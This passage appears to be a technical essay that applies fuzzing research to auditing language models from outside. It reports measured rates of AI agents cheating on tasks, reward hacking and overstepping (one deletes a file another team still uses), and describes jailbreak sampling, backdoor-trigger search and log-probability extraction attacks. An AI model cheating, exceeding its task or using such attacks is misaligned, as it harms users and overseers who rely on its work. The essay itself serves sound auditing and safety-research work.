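The agent had read the source code, so this result doesn't show that testers no longer need to see inside a program. The agent used inside information when writing the tests instead of when running them. For Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, it found rarely used features of the language by studying how the code processed them, then generated programs that used them. An agent with only the public documentation might have done nearly as well on a standard format such as BZip2, but Vikram and Padhye didn't run that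 comparison. A fair comparison would also have been difficult, because the libraries are public and Claude may have seen their code in training.

Access to the code didn't guarantee good use of it either. On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, the agent's generators covered 54% less than the human-written one, which used the library's own functions to build valid files. The agent had those functions in the source code it was given but never used them. It wrote the files byte by byte instead, and the library rejected many of them early.

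### Fuzzers that follow gradients

Some fuzzers search for inputs much as an attacker with a language model's gradients would. *Angora* (2018), by Peng Chen and Hao Chen, describes a fuzzer that treats a condition in a program as a distance to reduce. In the test for x + 3 = 13, the two sides differ by 10 when x is 0 and by 9 when x is 1, so increasing x helps. Angora uses gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to keep changing the input in the direction that shrinks the difference. It also tracks which input bytes affect each condition, so that it can change only those.

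This requires more information than ordinary grey-box fuzzing but avoids SAGE's slow analysis. It works if small changes to the input change the distance in a predictable way. A checksum, a number computed from all the bytes of a file to detect errors, is designed to change unpredictably when the file changes even slightly, so following the slope doesn't help. Chen and Chen also note that a fuzzer can't use gradients or symbolic execution to determine when it needs a longer input.

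*NEUZZ* (2018) trains a neural network to predict which parts of a program an input will reach, because ordinary programs are full of abrupt yes-or-no decisions that have no useful gradient. It then uses the network's gradients to choose which bytes of the input to change. Some attacks on closed language models use surrogate models in a similar way, and in both cases the gradients are only as useful as the substitute is accurate.

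Researchers disagree about whether neural program smoothing works for fuzzing software. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae and Eisele (2023) tested these fuzzers using more than 11 years of CPU time and more than five years of GPU time, and could not confirm the performance the original papers claimed. They also built an improved version, Neuzz++, but standard grey-box fuzzers still beat the neural ones almost every time.

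She, Pei and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of NEUZZ, answered in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal* that this conclusion was entirely wrong. They blamed noisy training data and several programming errors, including mistakes in how the study collected training data and results. After correcting these problems, they found that NEUZZ consistently outperformed AFL, the fuzzer that made coverage guidance popular, on Google's FuzzBench collection of test programs.

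She and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, but they name specific errors that others can check, so the re-evaluation can't be treated as settled. Their correction still wouldn't establish a general advantage for neural guidance, because Nicolae and Eisele's claim concerns standard grey-box fuzzers as a class, and AFL is only one of these. The dispute at least shows that the benefit is small or fragile enough for errors in the set-up to decide whether it appears. Angora is less exposed to this problem because it follows the program's own conditions rather than a learned imitation of the program.

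### How well coverage predicts bugs

Most of these comparisons measure how much code a fuzzer executed, but a tester cares about how many bugs it found. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, yet running the faulty code may not be enough. A line that divides by a number from the input fails only when that number is zero, so a fuzzer can run it thousands of times without a failure. Some faults also corrupt memory without causing a crash.

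Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours at a time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and then two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. The number of bugs a fuzzer found rose as it covered more code, and the correlation was very strong.

Coverage was still an unreliable way to choose between fuzzers. Where two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of programs. When the researchers ranked all 10 fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. After one hour of fuzzing, it was 0.38. Both measures rise as a fuzzer keeps running, so they can be closely correlated even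 if the fuzzer with the most coverage isn't the one that finds the most bugs.

*In Bugs We Trust?*, a July 2026 follow-up by Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues, suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the bug counts. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. Rankings by coverage were very similar between the halves, but rankings by bugs found were not, because bugs are rare and a few lucky finds can change the order. On the FuzzBench data from the earlier study, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs, the two predicted it about equally well.

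Coverage is thus a reasonable basis for the comparisons of web services and agent-written generators, particularly where the gaps are large. It is a poor basis for estimating how many bugs are left, and it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, so researchers have had to invent other measures for them.

The quality of the experiments is a more serious concern. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Although chance plays a large part in fuzzing, 63% of the papers used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. About 23% left out a relevant competing fuzzer, or even the tool their own fuzzer was built on. Eight papers gave the fuzzers unequal computing resources, and most of these favoured the new method, for example by not counting its preparation time.

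Some papers used a test but ran too few trials for it to work. The Mann-Whitney test, a common choice, uses only the order of the results. If two fuzzers run three times each and there is no real difference between them, the six results can fall into 20 equally likely patterns. In two of these, every result for one fuzzer beats every result for the other, so even a perfect win has a 10% probability of arising by chance, above the usual 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues found that 15% of the papers used this test with five or fewer trials.

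Claims about real bugs also had problems. Many papers report how many CVEs (entries in a public register of security flaws) they obtained. The reviewers examined 339 of these entries and found that the software's developers had acknowledged only 43%. Others were duplicates, concerned abandoned projects or were hidden from public view. When the reviewers tried to reproduce results from eight papers, they could not fully confirm the claims. They chose these papers partly because something in the evaluation had caught their attention, so the failures don't show how often results across the field would fail to reproduce.

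These problems matter most for small differences. Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran both methods ten times on YouTubeMock, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 81.9% and 26.0%. A new form of guidance that improves coverage by a few per cent in its inventors' own tests deserves much less confidence.

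## When many cheap tests beat fewer guided ones

Guidance takes time: SAGE took about 1.2 seconds to generate each new file for the Office application, and a random fuzzer can often run many files in that time. However, many of those random tests repeat behaviour the tester has already seen. Whether guidance is worthwhile depends on how the time it takes compares with the time random testing loses to repeats. Software researchers have studied this trade-off mathematically since the 1980s.

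### Random and partition testing

Early work compared random testing with partition testing, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. The classes might correspond to features of the program or to paths through its code. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that partition testing usually worked little better than random testing, even though random testing hits some classes repeatedly and misses others.

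Hamlet and Taylor started from a model by Duran and Ntafos that divides a program's inputs into 25 classes. Each class has a 2% chance of being one where the program fails on almost every input. Otherwise, the program fails on less than 5% of the inputs in that class. In this model, 32 random tests find a failure as often as 25 tests with one from each class. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the failure rates, the number of classes and the number of tests per class, random testing was still at least 80% as effective as testing each class.

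A simple case shows why the gap is so small. Suppose the inputs fall into 1,000 equally likely classes, and only the inputs in one class fail. One test per class is certain to find the failure. A thousand random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 3,000 random tests raise this to 95%. If a random test takes a third as much effort, those 3,000 tests take no more effort than one test per class, so partitioning gains very little.

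Partitioning helped more when random inputs seldom reached the failing classes. In one such experiment, partitioning found a failure 71% of the time, against 48% for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that the advantage comes from testing more heavily where failures are likely, not from dividing the inputs finely. By the same reasoning, an auditor who sends a chat model 100 questions on each of 20 subjects will probably learn little more than one who draws 2,000 questions at random from all 20, unless there is reason to suspect a particular subject.

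### How much slower a guided test can be

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) also accounts for the time each test takes. In its model, the inputs fall into groups, and either every input in a group fails or none does. A random test takes one unit of time and may land in a group already tried. A guided test takes c units, because the tester has to analyse the program first, but it always reaches a new group. The tester reaches confidence x when the groups tried contain a share x of all inputs. If no test has failed by then, the program works correctly on at least that share.

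Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size and a guided test takes twice as long as a random one (c = 2). After 80 units of time, the guided tester has tried 40 groups and the random tester about 55. The random tester then finds new groups more slowly, because more of its tests land in groups it has already tried. The guided tester catches up after 160 units, when both have tried about 80% of the groups. To reach 99% before the random tester, the guided tester needs a c of at most about 4.65.

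Groups of very different sizes are harder for random testing. If a few huge groups contain most of the inputs and a great many tiny ones share the rest, nearly every random test goes to the huge groups. Böhme and Paul derived a limit that allows for the worst case. Whatever the program, random testing will on average reach confidence x first if

c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. The limit is about 4 at 90% confidence, 37 at 99% and 368 at 99.9%.

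The figure of 37 comes from an arrangement in which k tiny groups share 2.7% of the inputs. The random tester tries the huge groups almost at once, then has to reduce the untried share from 2.7% to 1%, a factor of about e. Each random test hits a given tiny group with probability 0.027/k, so this takes about k/0.027, or 37k, tests. The guided tester, who picks untried groups without regard to their size, needs about 0.99k. Random testing therefore needs about 37 times as many tests, and is more efficient only if each guided test uses more than 37 times the resources of a random one.

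Random testing probably does better on most programs than it does in this case. Böhme and Paul simulated 1,000 groups with four distributions of group size, and at 99% confidence the guided tester was always less efficient than random testing when c was above 7.

The result changes if the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. One simulation divided the inputs into 1,000 groups, most of which each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Errors occurred in 20 groups, mostly small ones, and 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of the 20. A guided tester could take up to 100 times as long over each test and still find at least as many errors in the same time. Guided testing therefore has an advantage when there are many tiny groups, because each error counts equally here, however few inputs trigger it.

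Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to guided ones when the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. With groups of equal size and c = 5, the tester should switch after trying 80% of the groups. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods and often beat both. Microsoft used a similar order, running SAGE after tools that needed less computation.

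### Which assumptions fail for language models

The testing model assumes that a given input either always fails or never fails, which isn't true of a language model because it draws its tokens at random. Böhme and Paul note that testers can make the results deterministic by treating the source of randomness as part of the input, but an ordinary API customer can't control the random draw. A guided tester may therefore find a prompt that can cause a failure and still see a safe reply.

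Their random tester also draws uniformly from all possible inputs. Most strings of characters are gibberish, so testers of a chat model draw instead from questions that people have asked or that another model has written. The limit still applies if both testers draw from the same collection, but x is then a share of that collection. For example, 99% confidence from testing English homework questions does not apply to medical questions in Tagalog.

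The ideal guided tester doesn't exist either, because nobody can say in advance which prompts a model will treat alike. Real guided tests therefore often repeat what earlier tests covered, and they tend to get slower as the easy discoveries run out. Both problems lower the largest c at which guided testing still beats random testing.

One assumption instead favors blind testing, and it matters most for language models. The guided tester in the mathematical model chooses the next group at random, without knowing which groups fail. Böhme and Paul explicitly exclude methods that search for a single failing input, such as gradient attacks. An attacker who wants one dangerous reply doesn't need to try every kind of prompt. The limit is therefore relevant to broad audits of how a language model behaves across its normal uses, but it can't show that blind querying beats a search for one particular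 failure.

### Why each new bug costs more

The model also doesn't establish how much a larger budget helps. *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports a study of this question that used more than four years of processor time, two grey-box fuzzers and almost 300 open-source programs. Two of its three empirical laws describe the effect of adding machines. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor, and each further bug requires multiplying by that factor again.

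For example, one machine took almost six hours to make 166 fuzzing runs crash, while 512 machines would need less than a minute. Böhme and Falk also imagine that Google no longer finds new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million and finds five new bugs. By their law, an attacker who wanted to find another five would need at least 250 million machines.

The results for 512 machines come from dividing the times in single-machine records by 512, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. This method makes it almost automatic that more machines find known bugs sooner, but the growing number of machines needed to find each new bug is a real finding. Actual machines would find both kinds of bug more slowly than calculated. In a small experiment, 32 grey-box fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers.

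New bugs take more and more tests to find because random inputs trigger some bugs far more often than others. Suppose one bug appears about once in 1,000 tests, another once in 2,000, a third once in 4,000, and so on. Doubling the number of tests then reveals roughly one more bug each time. If a random test triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of bugs found after n tests is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs whose chances of discovery on one machine ranged from 1 down to about one in four billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The simulation produced the same steady gain per doubling that they had seen in the experiments.

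This pattern doesn't hold if only one bug is left. Böhme and Falk's third law applies instead, so doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding a given bug, until that chance is high. The pattern also fails if all bugs are equally hard to find. On three of the six programs they tested with the fuzzer AFL, new discoveries tailed off even faster than this pattern predicts, and on libxml2 they unexpectedly sped up partway through.

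The law describes a fixed fuzzer, and a better one can improve the chance of finding a bug. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for their views, Cornelius Aschermann replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. The agent-written generators had a similar effect on the BZip2 library.

An auditor with API-only access should be able to recheck known failures easily. After each update, they can resend the prompts that caused trouble before, and ten parallel connections will cut the time to about a tenth if the provider's rate limits allow it. Extra testing is likely to help less with finding new failures. If a model's failures vary in rarity as much as software bugs do, an auditor who triples their budget should expect only a few more findings rather than three times as many.

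### The price of a query and of a gradient step

A rough calculation shows how large c might be for a language model. In a common kind of gradient attack, each step uses the gradient to pick promising changes to the prompt, then runs the model on several hundred of the resulting candidate prompts and keeps the best. The computation a model needs is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it reads and writes. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the reply has 300, one query uses 400. Scoring a candidate requires only the probability that the reply would begin in a certain way, which might take 120 tokens. A step with 512 candidates then uses about 61,000 tokens, as much as 154 queries.

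The ratio is much smaller for a model that reasons before answering. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning for each query, the same step takes as much compute as 14 queries. But if the attacker also has to let the model reason before scoring each candidate, the ratio returns to nearly 500.

If each step counted as one of Böhme and Paul's guided tests, random querying with a c of 154 would reach any confidence from 63% to about 99.7% sooner than guided search. With a c of 14, it would be certain to be faster only up to about 97%. However, a single step is rarely a complete test, and a search may take hundreds of steps and still fail. On the other hand, the steps move towards a chosen failure, which Böhme and Paul's model doesn't account for.

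The calculation also leaves out the cost of judging replies. Suppose a query costs one cent and a gradient step $1.54. If each also requires paying a person a dollar to read the reply, the costs become $1.01 and $2.54, and c falls from 154 to about 2.5. So blind querying is cheap only if the oracle is cheap too. A script that checks a dosage costs almost nothing to run, but paying a doctor to assess whether advice is reckless may cost far more than the query.

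Outside testers and model developers have different choices. Outsiders can't buy gradient steps on a closed model, so they have to run a surrogate model on rented or owned hardware instead. A developer who provides gradients has to pay for staff and security. API customers pay the provider's profit margin and may run into rate limits.

### Repeated sampling of language models

Several groups have measured how often safeguards fail when testers keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent models up to 10,000 variants of each forbidden request and counted the request as successful if at least one variant got through. They succeeded with 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced by newer models. The success rate rose with the number of variants, roughly following a power law.

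The formula for software bugs helps explain this curve if we let pᵢ be the chance that one variant of request i succeeds. If every request had the same chance, taking about 460 times as many samples would raise the share of successful requests from 1% to 99%. A slower rise suggests that some requests are far harder than others, just as some bugs are far rarer.

More recent figures come mainly from public competitions organised by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. More than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. A later competition involved over 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that every model had failed at least once.

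Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has the latest results. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Success rates for models in the published ranking ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts at a 0.3% success rate would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

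The attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal and repeat what worked. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, and many of the 157,308 successes must be versions of the same few tricks. The competitions show that persistent testers still find failures in the newest models without an enormous number of attempts. But they don't show how many different failures ten times as many attempts would find, so they can't test Böhme and Falk's law on a language model. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% isn't evidence of progress, since the tasks and models were different.

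Researchers can also measure resistance by how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It ranked the models' safeguards from least to most secure.

### Measuring frequent failures from outside

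These testers were all trying to cause failures, but auditors also want to know how often a model fails when nobody provokes it. Simple sampling works well for this if the failure is frequent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

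Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At these rates, a tester would need about 125 runs of Astra on average to see the first case, but only one or two of Flash. A difference that large is easy to establish, but even 1,000 runs each of Astra and Sol would give about 8 cases against 11, which could easily be chance.

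It's unclear from the tracker's overview whether any developer gave Gray Swan more than ordinary access, but the test shouldn't require it. An agent's tools can run on the tester's own machines, so the tester can see that a file has disappeared without seeing inside the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an automated monitor read both the actions and the reasoning of models during cybersecurity tests. AISI still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the other four models in 7.8% to 12.6%. If the runs are independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4's rate is about three percentage points. So a few hundred runs are enough to show that cheating is common, but not to rank models with similar rates.

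Even frequent failures can go unnoticed if nobody checks for them carefully. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in the models and the set-up may explain part of this gap, but if the auditors overlooked the same behaviour each time, many more runs would not have closed it.

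The rate also depends on the prompts. When Kouremetis added strict warnings, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and an auditor whose prompts differ from those of real users may measure a different rate from the one users encounter.

### Where blind querying is the efficient choice

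If a failure occurs in a fraction f of ordinary use, a tester needs 1/f random queries on average to see it once. If a query and its automated check together cost one cent, a failure that occurs 0.8% of the time takes an average of 125 queries, or $1.25, to find. Any form of inside access is unlikely to save enough to cover its own cost in such a case. A random sample also lets the auditor estimate the failure rate, which a search aimed at failures does not.

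Catching the pharmacy assistant's misplaced decimal point, which occurs in one in ten million conversations, would cost about $100,000. Guidance can't lower that cost if every dosage question is equally likely to trigger the error. If a few odd phrasings cause nearly all the errors, the inputs resemble Böhme and Paul's many tiny groups, and a guided search could be worthwhile even if each test took 100 times as long. The tester usually doesn't know which is true, so it makes sense to start with cheap queries and change method when they stop revealing anything new.

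Cheap queries also work well for detecting serving failures if the tester has earlier replies from the right model to compare against. The tester can resend the same prompts and check whether each answer appears as often as before. Extra queries don't help with silent failures.

Blind querying is least suited to triggered failures. If a backdoor is triggered by a single eight-letter nonsense word, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at a cent each would cost about $2 billion. Using a hundred times as many machines would shorten the search but not lower its cost. The tester needs either a good guess about the word or a signal that shows when a prompt is getting closer.

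## What log-probabilities and embeddings add

A grey-box fuzzer finds the word "bad!" quickly because it gets feedback after each correct character. For a language model, the closest equivalent to this feedback is log-probabilities. Before a model draws a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A tester who can read the log-probabilities of the drawn token and a few alternatives can see how close the model came to answering differently.

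### A score that a search can climb

Suppose the pharmacy assistant must answer yes or no when a customer asks whether a double dose is safe, and "yes" is the failure. With the tester's first wording, the probability of "yes" is one in a million. The tester tries 50 other wordings, and the best raises it to one in 100,000. Someone who can read only the replies would need about a million of them for each wording to notice the improvement reliably. With log-probabilities, one query per wording is enough to see the figure for "yes" rise from −13.8 to −11.5. The tester keeps the better wording and varies it again. If every round of 50 queries raises the probability tenfold, it reaches one in ten after five rounds, or 250 queries.

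Few real searches would go this smoothly, and some would lose the signal altogether. APIs that return log-probabilities usually list at most 20 tokens. If the dangerous token isn't on the list, the tester knows only that it is less likely than the last token listed, and can't tell whether a new wording has helped. The search then gets no feedback on partial progress, like a grey-box fuzzer testing a program that compares all four characters in one step.

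Log-probabilities also make it cheaper to measure a known failure. Suppose an old version of the assistant says "yes" to a certain prompt 1% of the time and a new version 2% of the time. The number of replies a tester needs from each version to detect the difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This comes to about 2,300 replies per version. Because the failure is a single token, one log-probability reading per version gives the rates directly, as −4.6 and −3.9. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the tester would need more than two million replies per version, but still only one reading, as long as the token stayed on the list. Researchers also use such readings to forecast failures too rare to observe.

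One log-probability reading covers only one prompt, so estimating a failure rate across ordinary use still takes many prompts. Readings for the same prompt also vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks and got slightly different log-probabilities each time, scattered around a steady average. The readings vary because servers process requests in batches, where other customers' requests affect the rounding, and because successive requests may go to different machines. A careful tester would therefore average several readings.

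### Where the signal breaks down

The first difficulty is that log-probabilities are hard to convert into a failure rate when answers are long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 300-token answer in which every token had an 80% chance has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. That number is almost useless for estimating the failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the countless ways the model could word the same dangerous advice. Testers can instead measure something simpler, such as the probability that the reply begins "Yes, you can", but such a reply may go on to give safe advice, and one that begins with a warning may end with a dangerous dose.

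Customers also can't always get the probability of a text they choose themselves. OpenAI's customers once could, by requesting log-probabilities together with a setting that repeated the prompt in the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) mentions that OpenAI removed this combination in 2023.

Hidden reasoning removes most of the benefit of log-probabilities, even when the answer is a single token. Suppose the assistant reasons before it answers and concludes 2% of the time that a double dose is safe. After that reasoning, the final "yes" or "no" is almost certain, so the probability of "yes" is nearly 0% in 98 runs out of 100 and nearly 100% in the other two. The tester learns no more from the log-probability than from the answer itself, and needs thousands of runs again.

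If a doctor or a second model decides whether a reply is reckless, no token in the tested model's vocabulary corresponds to the verdict, so the tester has no log-probability for it to raise. The tester can instead ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and try to raise that. This restores a gradual signal, but each score depends on one randomly drawn reply and on the judge's opinion of it.

### Detecting that the model has changed

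None of the three problems applies to serving failures. A tester can check whether the model behind an API has changed without a judge or a long answer, and can use almost any prompt, because most changes to a model affect its probabilities on all prompts.

Text alone is enough to detect large changes. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They compare the replies in pairs and count the positions where the tokens match. If the API serves the same model, its replies should match the trusted ones about as often as the trusted ones match each other. A clearly lower rate indicates a different model.

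In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting that someone had compressed the model or added a watermark to its output. It was much less likely to detect a change that only stored the weights at half the usual precision. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more often than not, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code. When a different model replaced the original, the test nearly always detected it, except between close relatives such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, which it distinguished 75% of the time.

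Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (models as hosted by particular providers) for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights released by Meta, Llama's developer. If the test has a 5% false alarm rate, only one or two endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

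*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller, labelled "shadow API A" in the paper, gave replies under the names GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 that differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. A reseller that passes may still be cheating, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor sampled.

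Log-probabilities make such checks far cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the listed tokens. They take ten readings at each of two times, average each token's log-probabilities at each time, and measure how much the averages differ. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 readings into two random groups and count how often the groups differ by at least as much.

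They compared this with two text-based methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. Some had been fine-tuned for a single step, and others had lost about one weight in a thousand. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

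| Method | What the tester reads | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues designed both the log-probability method and the set of altered models on which it won, and most of the alterations are too small for Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues' test, to detect. The thousandfold difference in cost is harder to dispute, since it follows from the number of tokens each method uses. The difference matters little to an auditor who watches one model and can afford the $146 a year that Model Equality Testing would cost. For the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, hourly checks at these prices would cost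 about $27,600 a year with Model Equality Testing and $26 with log-probabilities.

In more than four months of hourly monitoring, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to confirm most of the suspected changes. When they asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

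A provider can also obstruct this kind of monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but not on its own API. A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and send it to the old model, though other prompts might reveal the change.

A newer method gets close to this sensitivity using text alone. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, but if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny rounding differences on the server can change the answer between runs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call prompts that produce such ties border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. To find them, they send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Even a very small change to the weights tends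 to break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

Hourly monitoring with border inputs reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 for $67. At least 73% of 131 commercial endpoints had a border input. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which shows that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a 14-billion-parameter model.

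Border inputs require a very low temperature and a visible first token, and the leading closed models often provide neither. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. On two Amazon endpoints, the method failed because the API hid the model's reasoning. Testers of such models have to compare ordinary replies instead, which can reveal that a provider has substituted another model but will often miss light fine-tuning. Anthropic's experience suggests that users can overlook even large problems. In 2025, server bugs degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

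### Who returns log-probabilities, and why others stopped

Claude models and the newest Gemini models return no log-probabilities, and OpenAI's models return none while they reason. According to the Google forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers were getting log-probabilities from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in early 2026, until their requests suddenly began to fail. One user, J_Kvt, still received them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

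In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer showed that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason, returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token. In January 2026, the developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 by turning reasoning off, but not when they also asked for replies in a fixed format. Turning reasoning off isn't an option with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason.

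Companies that host open-weight models provide more log-probability data. DeepInfra returns the log-probability of each token and of up to 20 alternatives. Pydantic, which makes software for connecting to AI models, lists the same option for xAI, though some Grok models may not support it. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, or 23%. Log-probabilities are therefore easiest to get for models whose weights a tester could download anyway. For these models, log-probabilities from an API are mainly useful for checking what the host is serving.

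One reason to restrict log-probabilities is that outsiders can use them to learn facts about the model. A model's last layer turns an internal vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens or more, so the scores can't all vary independently, and the pattern they follow depends on the vector's length. In 2024, two teams showed that an outsider who collects enough outputs can work out this length, which is a clue to the size of the whole model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the length at about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, also recovered essentially the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

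OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, but the finding may not justify removing log-probabilities altogether. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. They proposed milder defences, such as stopping customers from combining log-probabilities with certain other settings, and found that versions of the attack still work without log-probabilities but cost more. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that outsiders can use the same property to detect some kinds of model update, so hiding it takes away an auditing tool.

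The 2024 research may not explain why reasoning models lack log-probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message saying that such models don't support them, with no reason given. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users only guess at the reason.

### Two things called embeddings

OpenAI and other companies sell embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a tester with 10,000 candidate prompts can use them to remove near-duplicates and spread the rest over many subjects. This is a rough substitute for coverage, but it measures only the variety of the inputs. Hamlet and Taylor found with partition testing that spreading tests evenly gains little by itself. Vectors from a separate model also don't show where failures are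 likely. Embedding models have faulty tokens of their own, which *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes as "sticky tokens".

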